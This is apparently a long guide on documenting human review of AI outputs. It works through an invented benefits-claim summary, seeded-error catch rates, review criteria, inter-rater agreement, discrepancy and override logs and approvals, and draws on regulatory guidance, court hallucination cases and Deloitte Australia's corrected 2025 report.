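Written reasons are useful if they contain something the reviewer could only have learned from the evidence. "Reviewed and consistent with the file" fits any claim. "August payslip, net pay line: £1,340" takes no longer to write, and an outsider can check it in a minute. Long explanations are not necessarily better evidence, partly because a reviewer can ask a language model to write them. For the same reason, the reviewer should take the page or line reference from the original document, not from the AI's summary.

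### Seeded errors

None of these records would show how many errors reviewers miss. To estimate that, an office can take summaries that someone has already checked carefully, change a figure or delete a fact, and mix them into the normal queue. It records the location of each change in a separate list that reviewers cannot see. The office then uses the list to count how many of the changes reviewers caught and to withdraw the altered summaries before anyone acts on them.

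Suppose the office plants 30 errors in a month and reviewers catch 18 of them. Over the same month they also find 24 real errors. The calculation is short:

- Share of seeded errors caught: 18 ÷ 30 = 60%
- Real errors present: 24 ÷ 0.60 = 40
- Real errors missed: 40 − 24 = 16

Without the seeds, the office would have known about 24 errors and might have assumed there were no others. Any error rate it calculated from a sample of reviewed summaries would have been too low for the same reason.

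The estimate assumes that seeded errors are as easy to find as real ones, which may well be false. Suppose half of the 30 seeds are wrong figures, of which reviewers catch 12 out of 15, and half are missing facts, of which they catch 6 out of 15. The overall rate is still 60%. But if the 24 real errors they found consist of 12 wrong figures and 12 missing facts, there were probably about 15 wrong figures and 30 missing facts in total, so reviewers missed about 21 of 45 real errors. The office should therefore copy its seeds from errors it has found, and count each type separately. Even then, the seeds will not include errors that nobody has noticed.

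Thirty seeds are also rather few. If reviewers catch 18 of 30, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 42% to 75%. That would put the number of real errors between about 32 and 57, so reviewers may have missed as few as 8 or as many as 33, rather than the estimated 16. The record should give the counts as well as the percentage.

The catch rate measures how a group of reviewers performed over a period, so it cannot show that Marsh read this payslip. Her record could cite the latest test result, for example "team test, August 2026: 18 of 30 caught", alongside her own times and reasons.

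No rule cited here requires seeded errors. The ICO comes closest. It lists "mystery shopping" among its options to consider, and describes exercises in which someone provides deliberately misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI", to make sure that the reviewer's input is meaningful. The wording is hard to follow, and the ICO does not specify how many cases to use or what result would be good enough. Hopkins's version is clearer. He would want to know whether reviewers can catch realistic failures under their actual working conditions.

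### Gaming and surveillance

Staff may object that all this invites gaming, and they have a point, especially about time. If managers set a minimum of fifteen minutes per claim, people will leave the window open for fifteen minutes, and faster, experienced staff will have to pretend to be slow. Compulsory written reasons can turn into stock phrases within weeks. Seeded errors are harder to game because the obvious way to score well is to find them. They fail if they are easy to recognise or colleagues warn each other, so the office has to vary them.

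The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. A log of every file Marsh opened, when she opened it, and the share of seeded errors she caught is a detailed account of her working day. It is personal data, and a manager could use it to discipline her for reasons unrelated to checking AI. Reviewers who feel watched may also flag trivial differences to look diligent, which would slow the work without making it more accurate.

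Most of this risk comes from how managers use the data, so an office can reduce it without giving up the evidence. It can tell staff in advance that it plants errors, report catch rates for teams, and look at one person's review times only when someone disputes a claim or there is a specific reason to suspect empty reviews. It can also collect less data by logging which files a reviewer opened but not every keystroke or mouse movement, though even a log of opened files may be too much for a low-stakes summary.

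The same data can protect reviewers from blame. If an office gives Marsh 200 claims a day, the times will show that she could not have read them, and responsibility then lies largely with whoever set her caseload. If every team catches only about 60% of seeded errors, the office should probably look at the workload and the design of the summaries before it blames individual staff.

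## The criteria the output was checked against

If Helen Marsh writes only "reviewed for accuracy" on the benefits summary, an outsider can tell that she was satisfied with it but not what she checked. She could honestly write the same words whether she had compared the income with the payslip or only corrected the spelling.

### The four elements of a criterion

A usable criterion states the property that the output must have, the evidence to compare it with, the method of comparison and the rule for passing. For the claimant's income, these might be:

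- Property: the summary gives the claimant's monthly net pay.
- Evidence: the original payslip for the last full month before the claim.
- Method: find the net pay line and compare the two figures digit by digit.
- Rule for passing: the figures match to the pound.

If the criterion doesn't name the evidence, one reviewer may use the payslip and another the extracted text, and the two may differ. The criterion should also specify the method, because £2,340 and £1,340 look alike at a glance. Without a rule for passing, reviewers set their own tolerance, so one accepts a £5 difference and another sends it back. A tolerance can be sensible, since £5 makes no difference to someone £560 below the limit, but the office should set it.

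Some properties, such as "describes the claimant's health fairly", are harder to specify and leave a lot to the reviewer's judgment, even with the medical letter as evidence. The office can narrow the criterion with a rule such as "nothing stronger or weaker than the letter" and attach one example that passes and one that fails. The FRC's March 2026 guidance notes that tests of language-model output are often qualitative, and that structured criteria can reduce bias and inconsistency. The FRC is discussing tests that a firm runs before it approves a tool, but a reviewer checking a single summary has much the same problem.

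### What nobody checked

The record also needs a field for what the reviewer did not check. Otherwise, readers may assume that a pass covers everything in the summary.

The web version of the March 2026 guidance has such a field, in effect. The FRC used an AI tool to convert the PDF into a web page, which opens with a warning that no human has verified the conversion and that the PDF is the official version.

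On a benefits claim, a general warning like that would amount to admitting that nobody had done the work. Marsh's entry should be specific: "Not checked: whether the payslip is genuine; whether the claimant has income that the file does not mention; the paragraph on health, which does not affect this decision." If she could not apply a criterion, for instance because a page was illegible, she should record that here too, with the reason.

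### Fixing the criteria before the review

A reviewer who chooses the criteria after reading the output may choose ones that it meets, perhaps without noticing. Suppose the summary understates a claimant's savings by £40. Marsh might decide that this is close enough, while a colleague returns another claimant's summary for the same error. If the office has already written a rule for such errors, both claimants get the same treatment.

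Each set of criteria also needs a version number and a date. Suppose the office first added a household check in version 2.1, which took effect on 1 September 2026. If every record includes the version used, the office can find the claims that passed without that check and review them again.

Reviewers who work from a fixed list may stop looking for anything else. Marsh might notice that two documents give different dates of birth, which no criterion covers. She should record the discrepancy and mark it as added during the review, and the office can then decide whether to add a criterion for it to the next version of the list. She should not drop or loosen a criterion halfway through a claim.

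### Five kinds of defect

An office writing its first criteria can start from the FRC's list of five defects in language-model output. The FRC wrote it for audit firms, but it suits most summaries.

| Defect | Meaning | What the reviewer has to do | In the benefits claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model made the information up | Trace every fact in the output to a document | £2,340 appears nowhere in the file |
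| Omission | Information that should be there is missing | Read the documents, list what matters and look for each item in the output | The letter about the child |
| Distortion | The output misrepresents the meaning, emphasis or implications of information | Read the source passage in context and compare the sense | None; an example would be "will return to work" where a letter has "may" |
| Faulty reasoning | The argument or conclusion is illogical or unsupported | Work out the conclusion again from facts already checked | None; refusal follows from £2,340, but the figure is wrong |
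| Inconsistency | The output contradicts itself, or an earlier output, without good reason | Read the whole output, and compare it with any earlier ones | None; there is only one summary, and its figures agree with each other |

The categories overlap. Someone could call £2,340 a distortion of the payslip rather than a hallucination, but the label matters little as long as they find the error. The list is more useful for deciding what to check than for sorting mistakes.

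Omissions need separate treatment because only the source can reveal them. For the other defects, the reviewer starts from words in the output and traces, rereads or tests them. Every sentence of the benefits summary could be true and traceable to a document even though the summary leaves out the child. A blank under "household" might make Marsh suspicious, but she would have to read the original letter to learn that there is a child.

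The FRC illustrates this with an imaginary audit firm whose tool summarises a company's board minutes. The tool cites a passage for everything it includes, which makes hallucinations and distortions quicker to find. The firm still requires the auditor to read the minutes, and to study the cited passages more closely where the summary conflicts with what the auditor knows or affects the assessment of risk. The firm considered a lighter review in which nobody would read the minutes, but doubted that current models were consistent enough for that.

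A summary can be useful even if the reviewer has to read everything anyway. In the FRC's example, it helps the auditor to focus and may bring out patterns they would have missed. A benefits office that bought the tool to save reading time has a harder choice. One compromise is to open all 14 documents but read them only for income, savings and the people in the household. That is quicker than a full reading but will miss other omissions, which the reviewer should note in the "not checked" field.

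The FRC's general account of review covers more than the five defects. The FRC expects reviewers to evaluate whether the output is complete, accurate, internally consistent, suitable for its intended use and consistent with what they know about the company. Reviewers may form their own view first and compare the output with it. How thoroughly they review the output depends on which errors are likely to remain after other safeguards, whether a review would catch them, and how much harm a missed error would do.

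In another of the FRC's examples, a tool picks out contracts with a higher risk of misstated revenue. The auditor checks only whether the overall result fits their understanding of the company, not how the tool classified each contract. The auditor then tests the selected contracts in detail. The benefits office has no such later test, so a light review would be harder to justify before a refusal.

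### Checking a citation in three steps

When an output cites a source, the reviewer has to check that the source exists, says what the output claims, and supports the point. The best-documented failures come from courts, where judges and opposing lawyers look up citations.

*Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, describes an immigration lawyer's brief that cited two cases that never existed and attributed quotations to two real opinions that did not contain them. The lawyer then tried to correct the brief by replacing one invented case, "Eduardo v. Garland", with a real one, *Udo v. Garland*. The brief had cited "Eduardo" to show that reports on conditions in a country can support an applicant's fear of persecution. *Udo* mentions such reports only once, to point out that those in an earlier case had little value as evidence. Checking only that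 *Udo* exists would not have revealed this problem.

Software can help check whether a cited case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in a public database. Hicks says the tool does not show whether a case supports the point it is cited for, which still takes careful reading. Lawyers also have to check that no later court has overturned the case.

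A reviewer who checks only whether cited cases exist will miss many errors. *Geddes v. Loancare* (2026) describes an earlier California case, *Tercero v. Sacramento Logistics*, in which a lawyer cited two cases that did not exist, ten that did not contain the words she quoted and twelve that did not support her points. Looking up the cases would have caught only the two that did not exist. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Invented cases are probably the easiest for a court to notice, so the real share of subtler errors may be higher. The Ninth Circuit similarly worries that inaccuracies may do more damage in the long run because finding them often requires studying the source closely.

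The same steps work for the £1,900 income limit in the benefits summary. Marsh would check that the benefits manual has an entry for the limit, that the entry gives £1,900, and that this limit applies to the claimant. If the manual had a separate limit for households with children, the summary could quote £1,900 correctly and still use the wrong limit.

### How courts have responded

The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains the best-known count of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the count as 2,334 on 23 November 2026. In the UK, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

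Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, but it also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, points out that many entries record only a warning, and that the count is not a rate because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

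New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools and, Robert reports, does not consider the problem a major one. He may well be right about invented cases. The decline is weaker evidence that filings misdescribe real cases less often, because fewer people notice those errors.

In England, the High Court ruled on the matter in Ayinde in June 2025, and the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) applied that ruling to immigration cases. The tribunal's claim form for judicial review now requires the legal representative to sign a statement of truth that every authority cited exists, can be found from its citation, and supports the proposition it is cited for. A representative who signs but has cited false authorities should ordinarily expect to be referred to their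 regulator. According to the Upper Tribunal's summary of Ayinde in another ruling, lawyers must also check quotations, using reputable sources, but the new statement does not mention quotations separately.

The statement records that the lawyer vouches for the citations, but not how they checked them. The same ruling contains a better model, a judge's notes on four authorities cited in one set of grounds. For each, he set out what he had searched for, what he found and what was wrong. One was his own decision, cited with the wrong court and number and for something he had not decided.

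In Lnu, the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. The lawyers broke the rules when they signed and filed the briefs; the court stressed that using AI was not the offence. They made matters much worse by blaming typing errors and denying that anyone had used AI. A brief writer who was not yet licensed had drafted the brief, the lawyer named on it had only "reviewed" it, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases.

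The court also required every lawyer at the firm to attach a sworn statement to their filings for two years, according to *A.I. FLAMEOUT Lawyers Clipped for Hallucination Intoxication*, a law-firm blog post. The statement must disclose whether anyone used generative AI, name the tool, and certify that the signing lawyer personally reviewed the filing and verified the citations and quotations. An outsider would learn who checked the filing and what kinds of things they checked, but not which cases they opened. The oath gives the lawyer a strong reason to be truthful.

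Courts disagree on whether everyone should have to certify such checks. Vaquill reports that another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, considered but declined to adopt a general certification rule for AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a change to one set of US court rules that requires filings to include verification that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". That wording does not clearly cover whether a case supports the point it is cited for.

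A defensible record would have one line for each citation, giving where the reviewer found it, the relevant passage and the result. For the replacement case in Lnu, the line might read: "Udo v. Garland: found. Page 1205 mentions country reports only to distinguish an earlier case. Does not support the point."

### Testing whether the criteria are clear

An office can test its criteria by having two reviewers apply them to the same outputs without conferring. Suppose they judge 100 summaries, with these results:

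| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 80 | 7 |
| First reviewer fails | 7 | 6 |

They agree on 86 of the 100, which looks good. But each reviewer passes 87 summaries, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

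Here pₒ is the share of outputs on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance alone, given how often each reviewer passes an output.

- pₒ = 0.80 + 0.06 = 0.86
- pₑ = (0.87 × 0.87) + (0.13 × 0.13) ≈ 0.774
- κ = (0.86 − 0.774) ÷ (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.38 is poor for a decision about someone's income. The score is low because, of the 20 summaries that at least one reviewer failed, both failed only 6. Whether each of the other 14 passed depended on which reviewer checked it.

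Kappa can be low when failures are rare, even if the reviewers almost always agree. Suppose both reviewers pass 98 summaries and each fails one that the other passes. They agree on 98%, but kappa is about −0.01 because chance alone would produce almost the same agreement. If they instead agreed on 43 passes and 43 failures and split the other 14 evenly, kappa would be 0.72, even though agreement would be only 86%. An office therefore should not compare kappas from sets of summaries with very different failure rates, and it should record all four counts with the result. It can also add faulty summaries to the test so that the reviewers have enough failures to judge. Even with 100 summaries the estimate is rough, and the 95% confidence interval around a kappa of 0.38 runs from about 0.08 to 0.68.

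The disagreements are probably the most useful result. If 9 of the 14 concern children who stay with the claimant at weekends, and only one reviewer counts these children as part of the household, the criterion needs a definition of "household". After adding it, the office should give the criteria a new version number and repeat the test on different summaries, since the reviewers will remember the old ones.

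High agreement does not show that the criteria are good, since two reviewers who apply the same worthless check will agree almost every time.

### The criteria for the benefits summary

For the invented claim, the record would cite "Claim summary criteria, version 2.1, in force from 1 September 2026". The office would store the text once.

| Property | Evidence | Method | Rule for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
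| Monthly income is correct | Original payslip for the last full month | Compare with the net pay line, digit by digit | Match to the pound |
| Savings are correct | Original bank statements | Add up the balances on the date of the claim | Within £10, and on the same side of any savings limit |
| The household is complete | All original documents, including scans | List everyone who lives with the claimant at least four nights a week, then read the summary | Nobody missing and nobody added |
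| The income limit is the right one | Benefits manual in force on the date of the claim | Find the entry, read the figure and check which households it covers | Same figure, and it applies to this household |
| Every other fact that affects the decision has a source | All original documents | Trace each fact to a page and read the passage around it | No fact without a source, and none with a changed meaning |
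| The summary is consistent | The whole summary and any earlier ones for this claim | Read them through and compare facts that appear more than once | No unexplained contradiction |
| The recommendation is correct | The benefit rules and the facts as checked above | Work out the result without using the summary's figures | Same result |

Marsh has to check the last row last, because she can only test the recommendation once she has the right facts. The summary fails on income and household, and the recommendation fails because the income is wrong.

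## Discrepancies and how they were resolved

Helen Marsh found two discrepancies in the benefits summary, a wrong income and a missing child. Each needs its own entry because the two had different causes and require different follow-up.

| Field | Income | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | "Monthly income: £2,340" | None; the household paragraph does not mention a child |
| Criterion it fails | Monthly income is correct | The household is complete |
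| Contrary evidence | August payslip, net pay line: £1,340 | Scanned letter, page 1: one child, living with the claimant full time |
| Severity | Decisive: puts the claimant £440 over the limit instead of £560 under it | Serious: the same limit applies, but the amount payable could change |
| Likely cause | The model; the extracted text had the right figure | Text extraction; the model never received the letter |
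| Resolution | Changed to £1,340; refusal recommendation marked as unsupported | Child added; scanning fault reported |
| Resolved by | Helen Marsh, 14 September 2026, 14:22 | Helen Marsh, 14 September 2026, 14:27 |
| Corrected output checked again | Tom Reid, who ran the prompt, compared the new figure with the payslip at 14:50 | Tom Reid compared the new sentence with the letter at 14:52 |
| Search for related errors | Other figures in this summary compared with the file; all match | Search under way for other claims with unread scans |

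An error's severity depends on what would have happened if nobody had caught it. One wrong digit would have changed the outcome of this claim, while a summary could misdate every letter by a day and still lead to the right result.

The cause is only "likely" because Marsh usually has to infer it. For instance, she can trace the wrong income to the model, but she can't tell why it wrote a 2.

The second check is needed because corrections can be wrong too. If Marsh edits one line, Reid can check that line and anything that depends on it. If Marsh asks the model for a new summary instead, every line may have changed, so someone has to apply all the criteria again.

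### Keeping the original error visible

The record should keep the wrong income figure after the summary is corrected. A reader needs it to judge whether Marsh's correction was justified, and someone may have copied £2,340 into a letter or another system before she changed it.

The PCAOB's AS 1215 requires auditors to keep significant information that contradicts the final conclusions, along with records of the work done in response and of how the team settled differences in professional judgement. Auditors must also document what they did about each significant finding and the basis for their conclusion. The rule does not cover trivial slips, so an office that followed it by analogy would not need to record every trivial correction.

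The error should stay visible in the record, but the summary that staff use should show only the corrected figure, because someone could pick up the wrong one if both were there.

### Causes and adjudication

A discrepancy does not always mean that the AI was wrong. If Marsh had looked at July's payslip by mistake, she might have replaced a correct figure with a wrong one, and the office would have logged an AI error that never happened. Sometimes the source is ambiguous, as when a letter says that a child "stays with her mother most weeks" but leaves unclear whether the child is there four nights a week. Two careful people can also agree on what a medical letter says but differ on whether "struggles to walk far" is a fair summary.

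The record should distinguish these cases because the remedies differ. An AI error is a reason to check the model, the template or the text extraction, while a human error may point to a problem with training or workload. If the source is ambiguous, the office should ask the claimant rather than pick the reading that suits it. A fair difference of judgement may need no correction, though repeated differences suggest the criterion is too vague. An office that counts all four as AI errors will overstate how often the system fails and probably try to fix the wrong thing.

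Marsh can resolve the discrepancy between £2,340 and £1,340 herself because the payslip clearly shows which figure is correct. For harder cases, a sequence from the University of Glasgow is useful: human appraisal, independent AI appraisal, comparison, and adjudication. In the benefits office, Marsh would note the deciding facts from the documents, and the model would work from the same documents without seeing her notes. Someone would then compare her notes with the model's output, and a third person would decide any difference that the documents did not clearly resolve.

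The adjudicator needs the source and both answers, and preferably should not be told which answer came from the model. The entry should give the question, the two answers, the decision and the reason for it. Under AS 1215, an auditor who still disagrees with the team's final conclusion should document the disagreement, and Marsh should be able to do the same.

Adjudication covers only the differences that the comparison finds, so it would not catch the error if Marsh and the model both missed the child.

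### When one discrepancy obliges a search for others

The FRC's *AI in audit* gives an invented example in which the important problem lay in items the tool had not flagged. An audit firm uses an AI tool to look for possible fraud in journals, the individual entries in a company's accounts. The tool flags some entries because their value is unusual for entries with that description posted at that time. The auditors follow these up and find the values are correct.

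If the entries a tool flags as unusual turn out to be correct, something may be wrong with the ones it didn't flag. The FRC gives no figures, but suppose 60 entries are labelled "staff expenses", 55 for about £80,000 and five for about £200. The tool flags the five, which turn out to be ordinary expenses, so the auditors need to find out what the other 55 are. In the FRC's example, the auditors also look at the unflagged entries and find that the descriptions are wrong but the transactions are genuine. They conclude that none of the entries is fraudulent, and document both their reasons and why they believe the wrong descriptions are confined to the entries they identified.

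The firm's rules require staff to understand why it was reasonable for the tool to flag an entry as unusual, and to watch for signs that its assessments are systematically wrong for this client.

An office should search further if the same cause could have affected other outputs. Whatever left the scan unread clearly could have, so the office has to search every claim that went through the same software. The wrong digit may be a one-off, but the office can check with little effort by having software compare the income in each summary from that model version with the net pay in the extracted text. The record should state what the office searched, what it found and why it stopped.

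### Deloitte Australia's 2025 report

Deloitte Australia had to correct a report after publication, and the published correspondence shows how hard that can be. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had hired the firm to review an IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations.

Emails that DEWR (2025) released under freedom-of-information law show that an official checked the footnotes three days before the final version of 4 July 2025. The official sent Deloitte 12 "initial formatting issues", nine of them about broken links. None was about whether the cited works existed.

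Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed a book attributed to a law professor there, Lisa Burton Crawford, on a subject outside her field. He told the Associated Press that he had never heard of it (Castanet, *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*). On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of suspect references, which DEWR (2025) reproduces in a second set of documents. The list contained two books that Crawford confirmed did not exist, an article that apparently did not exist, and a real article under the wrong title.

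Deloitte replied that evening that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only" and supplied replacements for 11 footnotes. Five days later the journalist raised a more serious error, a quotation that the report attributed to a federal judge and cited to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The order contained neither the quotation nor those paragraphs. Deloitte later confirmed that its summary of the case had contained errors.

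Deloitte's explanation of the errors also changed. According to the department, Deloitte's staff had first described them as poorly transcribed citations. On 2 September Deloitte (2025) told the Department of Finance that the team had used AI tools to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of the court case. This widened the search for errors, because a transcription slip might affect only one footnote, while a tool that completed the citations could have altered any of them. The court summary also needed checking, since AI had shortened it. Deloitte wrote that its reviewers had corrected some errors before release but missed others, and that a further review had since found more.

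The firm delivered a corrected report on 26 September, after a review under its own chief risk officer. It had fixed the citations, revised the court summary and edited the text for clarity, and it maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. It also refunded A$97,587 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to an opposition party's press release that cited evidence to a Senate hearing (Greens, 2025).

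The correction also had weaknesses. Deloitte's first list of replacements cited the same real book chapter, without page numbers, in six footnotes that had cited various pages of one non-existent book. Rudge noticed that the published correction sometimes replaced one invented reference with five or more new ones. In Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, he argues that the original claim therefore did not rest on any particular source. Such a claim can still be true, but replacing its reference does not resolve the discrepancy until someone reads the new source and either confirms that it supports the claim or changes the claim.

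Readers also learned little about what had changed. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the web page for the report, mentioned "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" but not the court summary. Deloitte sent the department versions with the changes marked, under the subject line "Not for distribution". According to its letter, Deloitte added a disclosure to the report about an AI tool used to analyse computer code, but not about the AI tools that had worked on the citations. On 3 February 2026 DEWR replaced the corrected report with another version "to address identified corrections".

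The department's check of the citations comes closer to a good discrepancy log. It lists each citation with its page, a finding of "Accurate" or "Review required", notes, a link to the source where there was one, and any replacement from Deloitte. It has no columns for severity or cause. The findings are also inconsistent. The final report cites one Ombudsman report five times with the same number, but the department marked two of those citations as accurate and three for review, two of them because the number is wrong. A second reader comparing repeated entries would probably have caught this.

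On 14 October, Deloitte's chief executive apologised in a letter (Deloitte, 2025), accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The September letter had described a review that followed the firm's training and policies. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and a record of who checked which citation, and how, would have made it much easier to tell what went wrong.

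Correcting one report does not fix the process that produced it. According to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which relays the Guardian, a later Deloitte report on merging universities in Western Australia also contained invented references. The report added costs of $514 million and $145 million to get $399 million instead of $659 million. AI may not have caused that error, but a reviewer who checked the addition would have found it.

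### Recording a review that found nothing

A reviewer who finds no discrepancies should write "none found" and give the result for each criterion, for example "income: summary £1,340, August payslip £1,340, match", because an empty field does not show that anyone looked. Many of the citations marked "Accurate" in DEWR's log similarly have a link to the source that the official found.

False alarms belong in the record too. If Marsh suspects that a date of birth is wrong, then traces the discrepancy to a typing error in a landlord's letter, a one-line note will save the next reader from repeating the work. The note is also reasonable evidence that she was looking for errors.

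### Override logs and override rates

The ICO expects organisations to log when and why a human reviewer overrides an AI decision, and what reviewers considered in reaching their final decision. One concern is that reviewers can introduce new errors, and a stated reason gives someone else a way to check the override. These expectations come from regulatory guidance, not a list of fields in a statute.

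If the benefits office overrides the model's recommendation to refuse, the log entry might read: "Recommended: refuse. Not followed. Reason: August payslip shows £1,340, below the £1,900 limit." The log supplements the discrepancy entries but can't replace them. If the missing child had been the only error, Marsh would have corrected the summary, but the recommendation might have stood, and the log would then have shown no override.

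Managers often want one number from such a log, the share of recommendations that people override. A rate near zero is ambiguous, because the system may be accurate or the reviewers may be passive. If reviewers never override a correct recommendation, then:

override rate = share of recommendations that are wrong × share of those that reviewers catch

Two invented offices, each with 1,000 recommendations, can have the same rate for opposite reasons.

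| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 5 | 80 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 5% |
| Overrides | 4 (0.4%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 1 | 76 |

The log contains only the third row. To tell the offices apart, someone has to measure one of the other quantities separately. Seeded errors give an estimate of the catch rate. Another method is to have different officers decide 100 cases in which reviewers accepted the recommendation, using the documents but without seeing the recommendation or the first review. If these officers made no mistakes, they would probably find no wrong recommendations in Office A and about eight in Office B.

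Other data are easier to collect but less conclusive. Review times and lists of opened files can show that a recorded review could not have happened. If the office assigns similar claims at random and one officer overrides 3% of recommendations while the rest override none, somebody should look at both the officer's overrides and the colleagues' acceptances. Successful appeals reveal errors that reviewers accepted, although many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal.

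When the office discovers a past fault in the system, it can also use the log to test whether reviewers were checking the output. Suppose the system used an outdated income limit for a week in June and gave 30 claimants wrong recommendations. If the log contains 25 overrides for those claims, the reviewers were checking the limit. If it contains none, the low override rate in other weeks is little reason to trust the system.

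## The authorised action

After Helen Marsh corrected the benefits summary, someone with the authority to decide the claim still had to authorise a specific step, such as an award or a refusal. The record needs a separate entry for that authorisation.

A reviewer judges whether the output is right, while an approver judges whether the organisation should act on it for this purpose and at this point. The FRC gives the example of a tool that looks for leases in a set of contracts and summarises the sections it finds. An auditor could mistake an accurate summary of those sections for a summary of the whole contracts, and never look for other obligations that belong in the accounts. Conversely, if a summary misdates a letter, an approver could still sensibly let staff use it to send a claim to the right team, though perhaps not to decide the claim.

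### The fields of an approval

In the invented example, Amina Yusuf, a senior decision officer, took the decision after Marsh and Tom Reid had finished their checks.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Summary: use with corrections. Recommendation to refuse: rejected |
| Action permitted | Decide the claim on the corrected facts: award the benefit, count one child in the household, send the decision letter |
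| Version covered | The corrected summary that Helen Marsh signed at 14:31, identified by its digital fingerprint |
| Approver and source of authority | Amina Yusuf; the office's list of delegated powers, paragraph 4 |
| Conditions and limits | This claim only, not a fraud inquiry; the benefits system, not the model, calculates the amount |
| Expiry | 18 September 2026, 17:00, or as soon as new evidence arrives |
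| Reasons | Income of £1,340 is below the £1,900 limit; the letter shows a child living with the claimant full time |
| Time of approval | 14 September 2026, 15:10 |
| Action taken | Award entered on 14 September at 15:24; letter sent on 15 September at 09:05; no refusal letter sent |

Authority usually comes from a document that lists who may take which decisions. Recording only "team manager" is not specific enough, because a claimant may be able to challenge a decision made by someone without the power to make it, even if the facts were right.

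An approval needs an expiry date because facts change. If the claimant starts a new job on Wednesday, Monday's approval no longer fits the claim. A conditional approval also needs a follow-up entry. If Yusuf had written "subject to the landlord confirming the address", the record would have to show who obtained the confirmation and when. Without that entry, an outsider could not tell whether anyone had met the condition before the office paid.

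### Five possible results

An approver who can choose only "approve" or "reject" will have to squeeze different decisions into the same box. There are at least five:

- Use as is. The approval covers the unedited output, with no discrepancy left open that matters for this use.
- Use with corrections. The approval covers the corrected version only, so nobody may go back to the original.
- Reject. Nobody may use the output. The entry also has to give the next step, because the claimant still needs a decision.
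- Send to someone more senior. The entry names that person and the question they have to answer, and the office takes no action until they do.
- Decide without the AI. Staff go back to the documents and work out the result themselves, for instance because the summary has so many errors that correcting it would take longer.

Parts of one output can have different results, as they did here. If Yusuf had rejected the summary and asked for a new one, the new text would have needed its own review and approval.

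EU law will protect some of these choices. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can decide not to use them, or can disregard, override or reverse their output. A screen that only lets the overseer accept the output would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

### Approval while the outcome can still change

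Approval has to come before the action, or at least while someone can still stop it. If the office had posted a refusal at 11:15 and Yusuf had signed at 15:10, she would only have been recording something that had already happened.

An outsider can detect a late approval by comparing when the reviewer finished, when the approver signed, and when the action took effect. In the benefits record these are in the right order, with the last check at 14:52, the approval at 15:10 and the award at 15:24. The comparison works only if the times don't all come from the same source, because a late approval can appear to be on time if the approver types in all three. The review and approval times can come from the case system, but the time of posting should come from whatever sends the letters.

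Some software sends a decision automatically unless someone objects by a deadline. The entry should then read "no objection by 17:00" instead of "approved", since possibly nobody looked at the decision.

Occasionally an organisation cannot wait for authorisation before it acts. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, police who use AI to look for a suspect or convicted person in material recorded earlier will have to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The request goes to a court, or to an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. If the request is refused, the police must stop the search immediately and delete the personal data linked to it. Police will not need authorisation to make a first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence.

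Deletion does not undo everything, since an officer may already have questioned the wrong person. The same article partly addresses this by forbidding police to rely solely on the system's output for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. A benefits office has no such statutory procedure. If it has to pay someone urgently before approval, the entry should be marked "approved afterwards", give the times of payment and approval, and explain why the payment could not wait.

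### When a second person should approve

The same person can review and approve when the evidence is clear and a mistake would be easy to correct. A second person is worth the time when an error could seriously harm someone or would be hard to reverse. A second person is also worth the time when the reviewer has a stake in the result, such as a target for closing claims, or has rewritten part of the output and would be approving her own work. Marsh had changed the fact that decided the claim, which is a good reason for Yusuf to make the decision.

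The FRC suggests review by other audit team members as a safeguard against misuse of sound output. A colleague who did not ask for the lease summary may be more likely to notice if someone treats it as a summary of the whole contracts.

A second signature is less useful if each person relies on the other. Marsh may be less careful because Yusuf will look at the claim, and Yusuf may assume Marsh has read everything. The approver's entry should therefore state what she looked at, for example, "Read both discrepancy entries, opened the payslip and the letter, did not read the other 12 documents."

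An office that separates the roles should still let the reviewer halt a decision on her own. The European Commission's text of Article 26 will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A reviewer has little authority if she can only report a concern to a superior while the system keeps running.

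### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers the remote biometric identification systems for which Article 12 lists minimum log fields. An organisation may not act or decide on the basis of a match from one of these systems unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

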